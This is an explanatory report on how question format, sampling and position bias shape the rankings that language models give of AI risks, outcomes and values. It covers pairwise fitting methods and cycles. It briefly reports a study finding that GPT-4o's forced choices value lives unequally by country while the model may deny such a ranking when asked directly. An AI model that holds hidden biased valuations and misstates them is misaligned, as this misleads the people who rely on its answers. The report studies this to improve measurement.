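# Asking language models to rank risks and capabilities: how the question format shapes the ordering

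## What it means to ask a language model for a ranking

A large language model is a program trained on text to predict how a passage continues. Researchers ask such models which dangers are most serious, which outcomes they prefer and which tasks they can do, and report the answers as the model's ranking. The practice borrows from opinion polling and the psychology of choice. As is well known in both fields, the order can depend on how the question is asked. For example, a model may pick one risk as the worse of two, but give the other a higher severity score when it rates each alone.

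In this report, an item is one of the things to rank, such as a risk, an outcome or a task. The format is the form of the question and of the answer it requires, and the wording is the phrasing within one format. An ordering arranges the items from highest to lowest on one stated dimension. An artefact is a feature of the answers that comes from the format or the wording and disappears when these change. Much of the best evidence on artefacts concerns purchases, moral choices and facts, so applying it to risks requires some caution.

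### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step researchers call sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

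Suppose a prompt offers options A and B and requires a single-letter answer, and the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. One run produces one letter, which doesn't show how close the two probabilities were. Ten runs will produce A seven times on average, though any count from four to nine would be unsurprising. Even with a hundred runs, the standard error of the share of A answers is between four and five percentage points. A ranking based on one run per question therefore partly reflects chance.

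Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature T, which makes each new probability proportional to the old one raised to the power 1/T. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. The 0.7 in the example becomes 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token. For a one-letter answer, the most probable letter is the same at every temperature, but at 0 the software prints it every time whether its probability was 51% or 99%, so repeated answers don't show how strong the preference was.

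Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They diverged because servers process requests in batches. The batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. When the team fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a ranking, these small differences should matter mainly when two items are almost tied.

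Some recent models do not let users change the temperature. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and a post in the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's forum reproduces an error message from a model that accepts only the default of 1. Asking the same question several times is the obvious way to learn how firm these models' answers are.

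When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning becomes part of the text from which it computes its final letter, so chance enters earlier. In one run the model may write about death tolls and then almost certainly choose the pandemic, while in another it may start from how often hackers strike and almost certainly choose the cyberattack. The overall chance of A is the average of its chances after each possible piece of reasoning, weighted by how probable that reasoning is. The final letter's probability in a single run is a poor estimate of this average, so the whole run has to be repeated, including the reasoning.

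*PriceBench* (2026), a test of how models choose between offers when they act as booking agents, compared its standard prompt with four variants in six models. One variant asked for free-text reasoning first, and the others changed the layout of the offers or added a mild description of the client. The variants changed how sharply the models chose, and therefore the dollar values inferred from their choices, but not the direction in which they leaned. This result is reassuring for purchases with a visible price, but it is weaker support for questions about AI risk, where the options have no such stated attribute.

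### Five formats for five risks

The running examples are five AI risks: an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack on infrastructure, loss of control over AI, mass unemployment and mass disinformation. The table presents them in five question formats. Every prompt is about likelihood over the same period, so that the question stays the same when the format changes.

| Format | Sample prompt | How the answers become an ordering |
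|---|---|---|
| Pair | "Which is AI more likely to help cause by the end of 2035? A: an engineered pandemic. B: a cyberattack on infrastructure. Reply with A or B only." | Repeat for all pairs and combine the results |
| Ranked list | "Sort these from most to least likely to result from AI by the end of 2035: engineered pandemic, cyberattack on infrastructure, loss of control over AI, mass unemployment, mass disinformation." | Read the order off the reply |
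| Rating | "From 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), how likely is AI to cause mass unemployment by the end of 2035?" | Repeat for each risk and sort by average rating |
| Probability | "What is the probability, in per cent, that humans lose control over AI by the end of 2035?" | Repeat for each risk and sort by average probability |
| Open text | "Which large-scale harms, such as mass disinformation, is AI most likely to cause by the end of 2035?" | Decide which risks each reply names, then count or weigh the mentions |

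The formats differ in what they allow a model to express. Five risks make ten pairs, or twenty questions if the researcher presents each pair in both orders. Each pair question is a forced choice with no option to tie or abstain, so even a model with no preference has to pick a winner. Ratings allow ties, and five serious risks rated on a seven-point scale may produce several. A complete ranked list is one of 120 possible orders and cannot contradict itself, whereas ten separate pair answers can. An open question leaves the model to supply most of the items, and it may omit a risk it would rate highly if asked. The sample prompt above also slightly favors disinformation by naming it as an example.

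A comparison of question formats should keep the dimension being ranked the same. Likelihood is the chance that something happens, severity is how bad it would be, and urgency is how soon someone must act to make a difference. A model could reasonably rank mass disinformation first for likelihood, an engineered pandemic first for severity, and a third risk first for urgency if the time for useful action on it were running out sooner. These differences would come from the dimension rather than the format. But words such as "gravest" or "biggest" do not specify a dimension, so a model may interpret them one way when ranking a list and another way when comparing a pair.

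Survey research shows that people do distinguish between such dimensions. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios of what AI might do. Participants rated likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value separately. The experts gave higher likelihoods than the public but perceived lower risks. This result compares two groups of people, not two orderings of the scenarios, but it would be hard to explain if participants treated "likely" and "risky" as the same scale.

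### Measuring how far two orderings agree

Once two formats have produced two orderings on the same dimension, a rank correlation expresses their agreement as a number from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau is the easiest to work out by hand. Suppose ratings give the order disinformation, cyberattack, unemployment, pandemic, loss of control, and pair questions give the same order except that unemployment and the cyberattack change places. Of the ten possible pairs of risks, the two orderings agree on nine and disagree on one. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

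τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

The coefficient is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for exact opposites, and 0 for orderings that agree on half the pairs. With only five items, a high value is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Of the 120 possible orders, five (the identical one and the four that differ by one adjacent swap) reach 0.8 or more, so two unrelated orderings would do so about 4% of the time. The value also depends on the choice of coefficient. Spearman's rho, another common rank correlation, gives 0.9 instead of 0.8 for two lists that differ by one adjacent swap. Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the list, so swapping the first two risks, which would change a headline, lowers the value by the same amount as swapping the last two.

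A rank correlation between two formats also has to be compared with the correlation between repeated runs in one format. If two batches of runs in the same format correlate at only 0.8, then a correlation of 0.8 between formats is no sign of a format effect. A high correlation within one format doesn't show that other formats would produce the same ordering. When *PriceBench* resampled its 450 choice pairs 500 times, the mean rank correlation was 0.996 for its ordering by price sensitivity and 0.991 for its ordering by willingness to pay. These figures show that it had enough choice pairs to fix the orderings for that kind of question.

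### Preference reversals in people

Psychologists found format effects in human rankings long before language models existed. In the first experiment in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 students considered pairs of gambles with equal or similar expected value. One gamble in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

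A person who prefers the safe gamble to the long shot should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students, or 73%, set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe gamble higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Could careless answers explain this? Lichtenstein and Slovic checked with a simple model of error. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe gamble, the same in both tasks, and let students misreport their preference at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Write a for the share of answers that favour the safe gamble in both tasks, d for the share that favour the long shot in both, and b and c for the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The error rates then cancel out:

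p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability p, but the right side is about 0.29 when calculated from the students' answers, so no value of p fits. The closest fit, p = 0.5, would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers. Random error may have contributed, but it cannot have been the only cause. The same kind of check is needed for language models, because their answers also vary from one run to the next.

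Repeating a question in the same format is a poor test of whether someone has a settled preference. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen a safe gamble over a long shot all three times. Yet he had bid more for the long shot each time, offering 500, 650 and 550 points for it and always 400 for the safe gamble. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Either format alone would have suggested a settled preference, because his answers within each format were consistent.

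The usual explanation is that choosing and pricing draw attention to different features of a bet. People naming a price start from the amount to win and usually adjust it down too little, while people choosing have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money, because the prize is no longer in the same units as the price. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reports an experiment in which the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. In another study it reviews, 10% of reversals came from circular preferences and the other 90% from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly because people overpriced the long shot.

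The assumption that fails here is procedure invariance. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) defines it as the requirement that equivalent ways of eliciting preferences give the same order. Weighing meets this requirement, since a pan balance and a sliding scale agree on which of two objects is heavier, but preferences often do not. In one of the paper's problems, which Slovic recounts, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other respondents had to fill in a missing figure, such as the cost, to make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives. A direct choice seems to favour whichever option is better on the most important attribute, while filling in a number forces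 people to trade one attribute against the other.

For some years, economists tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding for economics, but they still found reversals after adding incentives and allowing indifference. Later experiments did eliminate them, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, especially about complex and unfamiliar options, rather than retrieve stored ones. He quotes a baseball umpire on his calls: "They ain't nothing till I call them." The market experiments suggest to me that inconsistent preferences can become consistent under the right conditions. This is compatible with people constructing their preferences, but hard to reconcile with the idea that stable preferences can never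 emerge.

Language models, like people, can give conflicting answers when the question format changes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports this for prices, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports it for values. The causes may differ from those in people.

### Three meanings of an "underlying ordering"

Although the order of the items can depend on the question, a researcher may still say that a model has an ordering underneath its answers. The most modest version of this claim is about behaviour, and says only that the answers show a regularity that persists when the format changes. To support it, a researcher asks about the same items on the same dimension in several formats and wordings, repeats each question, and checks that the orderings agree about as well between formats as they do within one. This evidence requires no access to the inside of the model,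 but it doesn't show why the regularity exists. A model might rank the pandemic first in every format because its training text so often calls pandemics the worst case.

A different claim concerns latent scores, which are numbers that a researcher fits to the items so that the differences between them predict the model's choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses forced choices between two states of the world, presents each pair in both orders, and pools the answers into a probability that the model picks one over the other. Scores fitted to such data are somewhat more credible if they also predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. But accurate predictions show only that the model's choices between pairs follow a consistent order. If a model always picked the risk with the longer name, its choices would fit a set of scores perfectly, but the ordering could change if someone shortened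 "loss of control over AI" to "rogue AI".

The strongest claim is that some state inside the model represents the ordering and causes the answers. To test this, a researcher has to find a quantity in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt, that tracks the items' positions in the ordering. The researcher then has to change that quantity and see whether the answers change as predicted, because activations also carry information about topic, tone and word frequency, any of which may happen to correlate with the ranking. If the answers change in pair questions but not in ratings or lists, the state is specific to pair questions and is not a general ranking of the risks.

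## Pairwise questions and the scores fitted to them

A pair question produces a single letter, so researchers need many questions to order even a short list. They ask about each pair in both orders, repeat the questions, turn the answers into win rates, and often fit a latent score to each item. The result depends a good deal on how they treat pairs where the model's answer changes with the order of the options.

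### From pairs to win rates

A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers present each pair in both orders equally often, which is called counterbalancing, because many models lean towards the first or the second option regardless of its content. They also ask each question in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation. In one long conversation, the model's earlier answers would influence its later ones, and it might continue a pattern instead of comparing the two risks.

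The table contains invented answers to the question of which risk AI is more likely to help cause by the end of 2035. The model answers ten times with the two risks in each order, so each pair has 20 answers. Each row shows how often the risk on the left beat each risk at the top.

| Risk | Disinformation | Cyberattack | Unemployment | Pandemic | Loss of control | Wins out of 80 | Win rate | Latent score |
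|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | – | 12 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 61 | 76% | 1.0 |
| Cyberattack | 8 | – | 14 | 15 | 16 | 53 | 66% | 0.6 |
| Unemployment | 5 | 6 | – | 10 | 14 | 35 | 44% | −0.2 |
| Pandemic | 4 | 5 | 10 | – | 13 | 32 | 40% | −0.4 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | – | 19 | 24% | −1.0 |

The simplest ordering sorts the risks by win rate. An older method ignores the margins and gives each item +1 for every opponent it beats, −1 for every opponent it loses to and 0 for a tie. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), which ranks candidate translations this way, traces the idea to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. Here disinformation scores 4, the cyberattack 2 and loss of control −4. Unemployment and the pandemic both score −1, because they tied with each other and had the same results against the other three risks.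 Win rates separate them only because unemployment won one more of the 20 answers than the pandemic did against each of those three, a difference that could easily be chance.

If a model never contradicted itself and never declared a tie, five items would always score 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), which had a model compare texts by quality, uses the distance between the actual scores and this sequence to estimate how often the model errs. The estimate only detects errors that change the sequence, so it would miss a consistent habit such as always picking the longer text.

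### Fitting latent scores

Latent scores turn the win counts into positions on a line. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item i has one score sᵢ, and the chance that it beats item j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the scores, a program can start with every score at 0, which predicts 40 wins out of 80 for each risk. Disinformation won 61, so the program raises its score, and loss of control won 19, so the program lowers its score. It keeps adjusting the scores until every risk's predicted total matches its actual total. The last column of the table shows the fitted scores. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so by convention the scores average 0.

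For disinformation, the fitted scores predict 12.0, 15.5, 15.9 and 17.6 wins against the other four risks. The actual counts were 12, 15, 16 and 18. The method requires both sets to add up to the same total, 61, but it doesn't require the individual counts to agree. Their closeness suggests that one number per risk is an adequate summary of these answers.

When every pair has the same number of answers, Bradley–Terry scores put the items in the same order as win rates do, so the fit doesn't change the ordering in the table. It adds distances between the items, predictions a researcher can check, and a way to handle lists where some pairs have no answers. But if disinformation had won all 80 answers, no finite score would be high enough, and the researcher would have to impose a limit.

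The Thurstonian model gives each item a mean μ and a variance σ². Each time a question comes up, the model draws a score for both items from normal distributions, and the higher draw wins:

P(i beats j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If all items have the same variance, the results are hard to tell from those of Bradley–Terry. Separate variances make a difference for items that the model treats inconsistently. Suppose two risks have means 1 apart. If each has a variance of 0.5, the one with the higher mean wins 84% of the time. If one of them has a variance of 3.5 instead, that falls to 69%. "Loss of control over AI" might have a large variance if the model takes it to mean a sudden takeover in some runs and gradual dependence in others.

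### Position bias and counterbalancing

Suppose a model takes the first option with probability b whatever it says, and otherwise picks the cyberattack over the pandemic with probability p. The cyberattack then wins with these probabilities:

- listed first: b + (1 − b)p
- listed second: (1 − b)p

With p = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the two values are 0.82 and 0.42. A researcher who always listed the pandemic first would report the wrong winner. The average over both orders is 0.62, which has the right winner but a smaller margin than 0.7. In general the average is

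0.5 + (1 − b)(p − 0.5)

so counterbalancing multiplies the margin by 1 − b and keeps the winner for any b below 1.

The results from the two orders are also enough to remove the bias. The gap between them equals b, here 0.40, and dividing 0.42 by 1 − b gives back 0.70. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023), on judging generated text, instead counts how often each slot wins across all comparisons and reweights the model's probabilities to offset the imbalance. This applies one correction to the whole set, so it works best when the bias is about equally strong in every pair.

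Even a counterbalanced design can distort the scores if the strength of the bias varies between pairs. If one pair has p = 0.8 and b = 0.5, and another has p = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the averages over the two orders are 0.65 and 0.68, so the stronger preference appears weaker. The preferred item still wins in both pairs, but win rates and latent scores also depend on the margins, and enough pairs like these could put two risks in the wrong order.

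*LCES* (2025), which scores student essays from pairwise comparisons, measured how often a model's choice changed when the two essays swapped places. GPT-4o was among the more consistent models, and the much smaller Mistral-7B was particularly inconsistent. Correcting for position made only a small difference, even for Mistral-7B, whose agreement with the reference scores rose from 0.510 to 0.536 on one set of essays, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement on another set rose from 0.649 to 0.653, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.633 to 0.630. However, graders largely agree on which essays are better, and risks may be harder to tell apart.

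Having a model reason in writing before it answers does not reliably reduce the effect of option order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared models' judgments of the same two responses in both orders, with and without reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning sometimes increased the average gap between the two orders, but it always reduced the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. So reasoning seems to produce more cases where the order changes the verdict drastically, possibly because a model that has argued for one option in writing then picks it with near certainty, even if its initial preference was slight.

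### Preferences over 500 outcomes

Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues used this procedure in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates Earth. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, ten times in each order. Because the question was about preference, the results do not carry over directly to likelihood or severity.

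The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The team asked about 8,965 of them and fitted a Thurstonian model with 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. They then checked how often the language model usually chose the outcome with the higher fitted score in pairs left out of the fit. It did so in 92.0% of pairs for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

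They also measured confidence, the share of a pair's 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome. GPT-4o averaged 90.3% and the random model 58.7%. Chance alone would give an average of about 58.8%, not 50%, because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.

The paper's main finding is that coherence rises with scale. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted scores correlates at 0.76 with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which measures capability rather than size. Cycles also become rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. A model that does well on MMLU may simply be better at reading two options and answering in the required form, which would also make its choices easier to predict. The finding is evidence that stronger models answer preference questions more consistently, but weaker evidence that they have acquired something that weaker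 models lack, such as a system of values.

The choice of items probably also raises the accuracy, because a list that contains both a kayak and a global catastrophe should have many easy pairs. Five grave AI risks are much closer together, so the same model could score 92% on the broad list and a good deal less on the risks. Researchers therefore have to measure the fit again for each new set of items.

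Stronger models also produce more similar scores. The team suggests that overlapping training data is the reason. If so, five models that all rank the pandemic first shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

Another limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that each outcome's score depends on what the model assumes about the present. A model that assumed cancer had already been cured might give "cancer has been cured" a low score. In risk questions, "mass disinformation" may likewise rank low on urgency either because the model rates it as minor or because it assumes the damage has already happened.

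In an appendix, the team tested whether superficial changes to the questions alter the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also placed the questions after long records of software engineering work. In each case they reported high correlations between the fitted means from different versions. Changing the temperature had almost no effect (correlations were above 0.99), but GPT-4o's scores were more sensitive to the number of answers per question.

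These checks make it unlikely that the scores result from the wording of one prompt. But every version still forces a choice between two outcomes, so the checks test the question's wording and not its format. They also cover only two closely related models. A correlation over 500 very different outcomes can stay high even when neighbouring items swap places, and the order of neighbouring items is most of what matters in a short list of serious risks.

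### Does a forced choice create the preference?

A forced choice doesn't allow ties, so critics can argue that the method creates the preferences it reports. *Utility Engineering* replies that indifference still shows up in the data. A model with no preference should pick each outcome about half the time, and the fit will then give the two outcomes similar scores.

But a model without a preference may always answer "A" instead of choosing at random. If the researcher asked in only one order, the outcome printed under A would win every time, and the data would show a firm preference that the model doesn't have. With both orders, each outcome wins ten of the 20 answers, which gives the correct 50%. The reply therefore holds in this case, but only because the researcher counterbalanced the order.

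The team also argues that models express indifference by answering "A" whichever order the options come in. When asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. So the model was responding to the options, and the order effect appeared where the two were plausibly close in value. The favoured letter varies by model. In their least confident pairs, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B".

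The example is persuasive, but it leaves a wide gap between $1,000 and $10,000, and it would be useful to test many sums in between. If GPT-4o were truly indifferent at $3,000, a somewhat larger sum should make it choose the money. If it kept answering "A" from $1,500 to $8,000, the fit would have to treat both sums as equal to a car, even though the model would surely choose $8,000 over $1,500. That pattern would mean the comparison was too difficult or too coarse for the model, not that the options were equally good.

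The team also found that averaging over both orders makes the fitted scores predict held-out choices much better across a wide range of models. This supports averaging, but it doesn't establish that order effects mean indifference. In the example with p = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the model has a preference, and averaging still improves the data by removing a distortion. Better evidence would be that order effects occur mostly between outcomes with similar scores. The researcher would have to compute those scores from other pairs, because a pair whose answer flips with the order pulls its own two scores together.

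The reply works less well for tie-breaks based on content. If a model considers two risks equally likely but always chooses the one that sounds more dramatic, it will give the same answer in both orders and in every repeat. It will therefore appear 100% confident, and counterbalancing will not reveal the problem. Rewording the items or allowing ties could expose this habit.

This matters for the paper's most striking result. The team offered quantities of various goods, such as lives from different countries, and fitted a curve to the scores for each good:

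U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the quantity, and a and b are fitted numbers (this b is unrelated to position bias). The point where two curves reach the same height gives an exchange rate. GPT-4o's implied rate was roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the paper notes that the model may deny any such ranking when asked directly.

A tie-break probably doesn't explain this by itself. A model that valued all lives equally would choose the option with more lives and face a tie only when the numbers were equal, so its exchange rate should be close to one. Low sensitivity to numbers is a more serious worry. If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their b values. With a gap of 1.15, a slope of 0.5 gives a rate of about 10, and a slope of 0.25 gives about 100. So if a model's choices depend little on quantity,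 a modest difference between countries can produce a very large exchange rate. The result suggests that GPT-4o's forced choices favour some countries over others, but the factor of ten is much less certain than the direction.

### A stable ordering from unstable pairs

A more recent experiment found a mostly stable ordering, although the answers to individual pairs were very unstable. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) took 32 qualities, such as honesty, pride and clarity about one's own preferences, from five psychological questionnaires and asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. Each model compared all 496 pairs in both orders, answering once per order with reasoning turned off.

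Each pair appeared in eight framings, which combined three variables: whether the improvement was free or came at the expense of the other quality, whether the update was for the model itself or for "an AI assistant", and whether the question was what the model should choose or what its developers should choose. Putting every pair to four models in both orders and all eight framings produced 31,744 answers. When the two orders of a pair gave different winners, Yazan scored the pair as a tie and gave each quality half a win.

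Honesty had the highest average win rate across models in the baseline framing, at 84.3%, and pride had the lowest, at 9.7%. Yazan then changed one feature of the framing at a time and compared each quality's new win rate with its baseline. Of the 384 changes in win rate tested (32 qualities, four models, three framing changes), 26 were significant after correction for multiple testing. Sixteen of these came from changing who receives the update. With Claude Sonnet 5, for example, pride's win rate was 17.7% when the update was for the model itself and 37.1% when it was for another assistant. Changing the recipient arguably changes the question and not just its wording, so these shifts need not count against the method.

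The results for individual pairs were much less stable. The table shows the share of pairs whose winner changed when the options swapped places. It also shows Yazan's index of position bias, which is 0 if position makes no difference and 1 if the model always picks the same slot.

| Model | Winner changes with the order | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.8% | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.8% | 0.11 |
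| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43.8% | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% | 0.45 |

The ordering can be stable even if nearly half of a model's pairs flip, partly because a flipped pair becomes a tie, which favours neither quality. Suppose a quality ties in 14 of its 31 pairs and wins 14 of the other 17. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is (14 + 7)/31, or 68%. In another framing, different pairs may tie, but the win rate will stay about the same if the quality still wins most of the pairs that don't. Any slot bias also has little effect on the difference between framings, because it cancels within each one.

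Small shifts are hard to detect because ties pull every win rate towards 50% and each rate is based on only 31 pairs. The significant shifts that Yazan describes range from 11 to 34 percentage points. The 358 comparisons without a significant shift may include some real changes of five or ten points, enough to reorder qualities in the middle of the list, where win rates are close. The results are stronger evidence for a stable top and bottom than for a stable ordering of all 32 qualities.

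The two columns also help separate bias from chance. A model that answered at random would flip on about half of its pairs but favour neither slot, so its index would be near 0. If the index is the share of answers in the favoured slot minus the share in the other, which fits Yazan's description, it also equals the share of pairs where the model picked the favoured slot both times minus the share where it picked the other slot both times. Under that definition, those shares are about 46% and under 1% for Claude Sonnet 5, so its flips were almost entirely position bias. For GPT-5.6 Terra, they are about 13% and 6%, so chance must have played a larger part. More repeats would make GPT-5.6 Terra's results more precise, but repeating a question in one order would only reproduce Claude Sonnet 5's bias.

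These rates also complicate the claim in *Utility Engineering* that order effects become rare as models improve. Claude Sonnet 5 is far newer than the models in that paper, yet almost half its pairs flipped. This may be because of the items. Yazan's qualities are all desirable and some are nearly synonymous, so a model could well be indifferent between many of them. His data can't show whether it was indifferent, because a model with a clear preference and a strong bias toward one slot could produce the same flips.

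### The cost of longer lists

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so doubling a long list means asking about four times as many questions. The table assumes ten answers for each pair in each order.

| Items | Pairs | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 200 |
| 32 | 496 | 9,920 |
| 144 | 10,296 | 205,920 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 2,495,000 |

These figures are for one model and one wording. The computation is modest if each answer is a single letter, but a model that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens per answer.

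Asking each question fewer times reduces the number of answers needed. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 answers. The fitted Thurstonian scores matched 92.79% of the model's preferences. This figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 92.0% on the 500 outcomes. Autenrieth tested the scores against the same preferences he had used to fit them, while GPT-4o's figure came from held-out pairs. Many of his pairs must also have been easy, because the scenarios included, for each teaching principle, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it.

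Yazan collected even fewer answers, only one per order. This is enough to classify a pair as a win, a loss or a tie, but not to tell a 60% preference from a 95% one. His win rates are still usable because each averages over 31 opponents. With five risks, each has only four opponents, so a single chance answer would change its win rate far more. Short lists therefore need more repeats per pair, which is feasible because they have few pairs.

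The alternative is to skip most pairs. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which ranks texts by how biased they are, calls the choice of pairs "matchmaking" and treats it as a separate component from the rating system. Mazeika's team began with a random set of pairs in which each of its 500 outcomes appeared twice, and fitted a first set of scores. The team then added pairs in batches, choosing outcomes that had close scores and few comparisons so far, and refitted the scores after each batch. This method used about 7% of all pairs. The team reports that the resulting scores predicted choices better than scores fitted to the same number of random pairs.

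Skipping pairs makes latent scores necessary, because raw win rates are no longer comparable. An outcome compared mostly with high-ranking ones will have a low win rate even if it should rank high itself. The selection also favours close pairs, where the car example suggests that models default to one slot, so asking in both orders matters even more than in a complete design. For a list of five or ten risks, there is little reason to skip pairs. Ten risks make only 45 pairs, or 900 answers if each pair is asked ten times in each order, and a complete set lets the researcher check every triple of risks for cycles.

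## Cycles in pairwise answers

Suppose a model usually picks the pandemic over the cyberattack, the cyberattack over mass unemployment, and mass unemployment over the pandemic. No ordering of the three risks agrees with all of these answers. Researchers call such a triple a cycle, and a set of answers without cycles transitive. A program can still produce a ranking by fitting latent scores to cyclic answers, so researchers have to check for cycles separately.

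Some cycles mean very little because they can arise by chance. The three pairwise questions about a triple have eight possible sets of answers, and two of these are cycles. A model that answered each question once, at random, would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Because answers vary from run to run, the useful definitions concern probabilities. Write p(A,B) for the probability that a model picks A over B, and take any triple where p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. The answers satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if

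p(A,C) ≥ 1/2

and strong stochastic transitivity if

p(A,C) ≥ max( p(A,B), p(B,C) )

In the invented table of risk answers, disinformation beat the cyberattack 60% of the time and the cyberattack beat unemployment 70% of the time. The weak condition requires disinformation to beat unemployment at least half the time, and the strong condition requires at least 70%. Disinformation beat unemployment 75% of the time, so both conditions hold.

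When the weak condition fails, the choices that the language model makes more often than not form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. When only the strong condition fails, these majority choices still form a single ordering, but A beats C by a smaller margin than the condition requires. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, because the gap between the scores of A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C.

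Measured win rates vary around the true probabilities, so chance alone can produce an apparent cycle. If two risks are exactly tied and the pair gets 20 answers, there is about a one-in-four chance that a particular one wins at least 12. Three 12-to-8 results that form a cycle are therefore weak evidence of a true cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) presents a formal test of the weak condition.

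### How consistent orderings add up to a cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how a majority vote can produce a cycle even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Here is his case with three risks:

| Share of answers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Pandemic | Cyberattack | Unemployment |
| 1/3 | Cyberattack | Unemployment | Pandemic |
| 1/3 | Unemployment | Pandemic | Cyberattack |

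The pandemic ranks above the cyberattack in the first and third orderings, the cyberattack ranks above unemployment in the first and second, and unemployment ranks above the pandemic in the second and third. Each risk therefore beats one of the others by two thirds to one third and loses to the other by the same margin, so all three have a win rate of 50%. The Bradley–Terry model would give them identical scores and predict an even split in every pair, although the language model picks one risk in each pair twice as often as the other.

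A language model could behave like Condorcet's voters if it approached the question differently across runs, for example by thinking about past events in some and future technology in others. Each approach might give a consistent ordering. But each question starts a fresh conversation, so the model may use different approaches for different answers, and the totals combine those answers.

### Cycles in models that judge text

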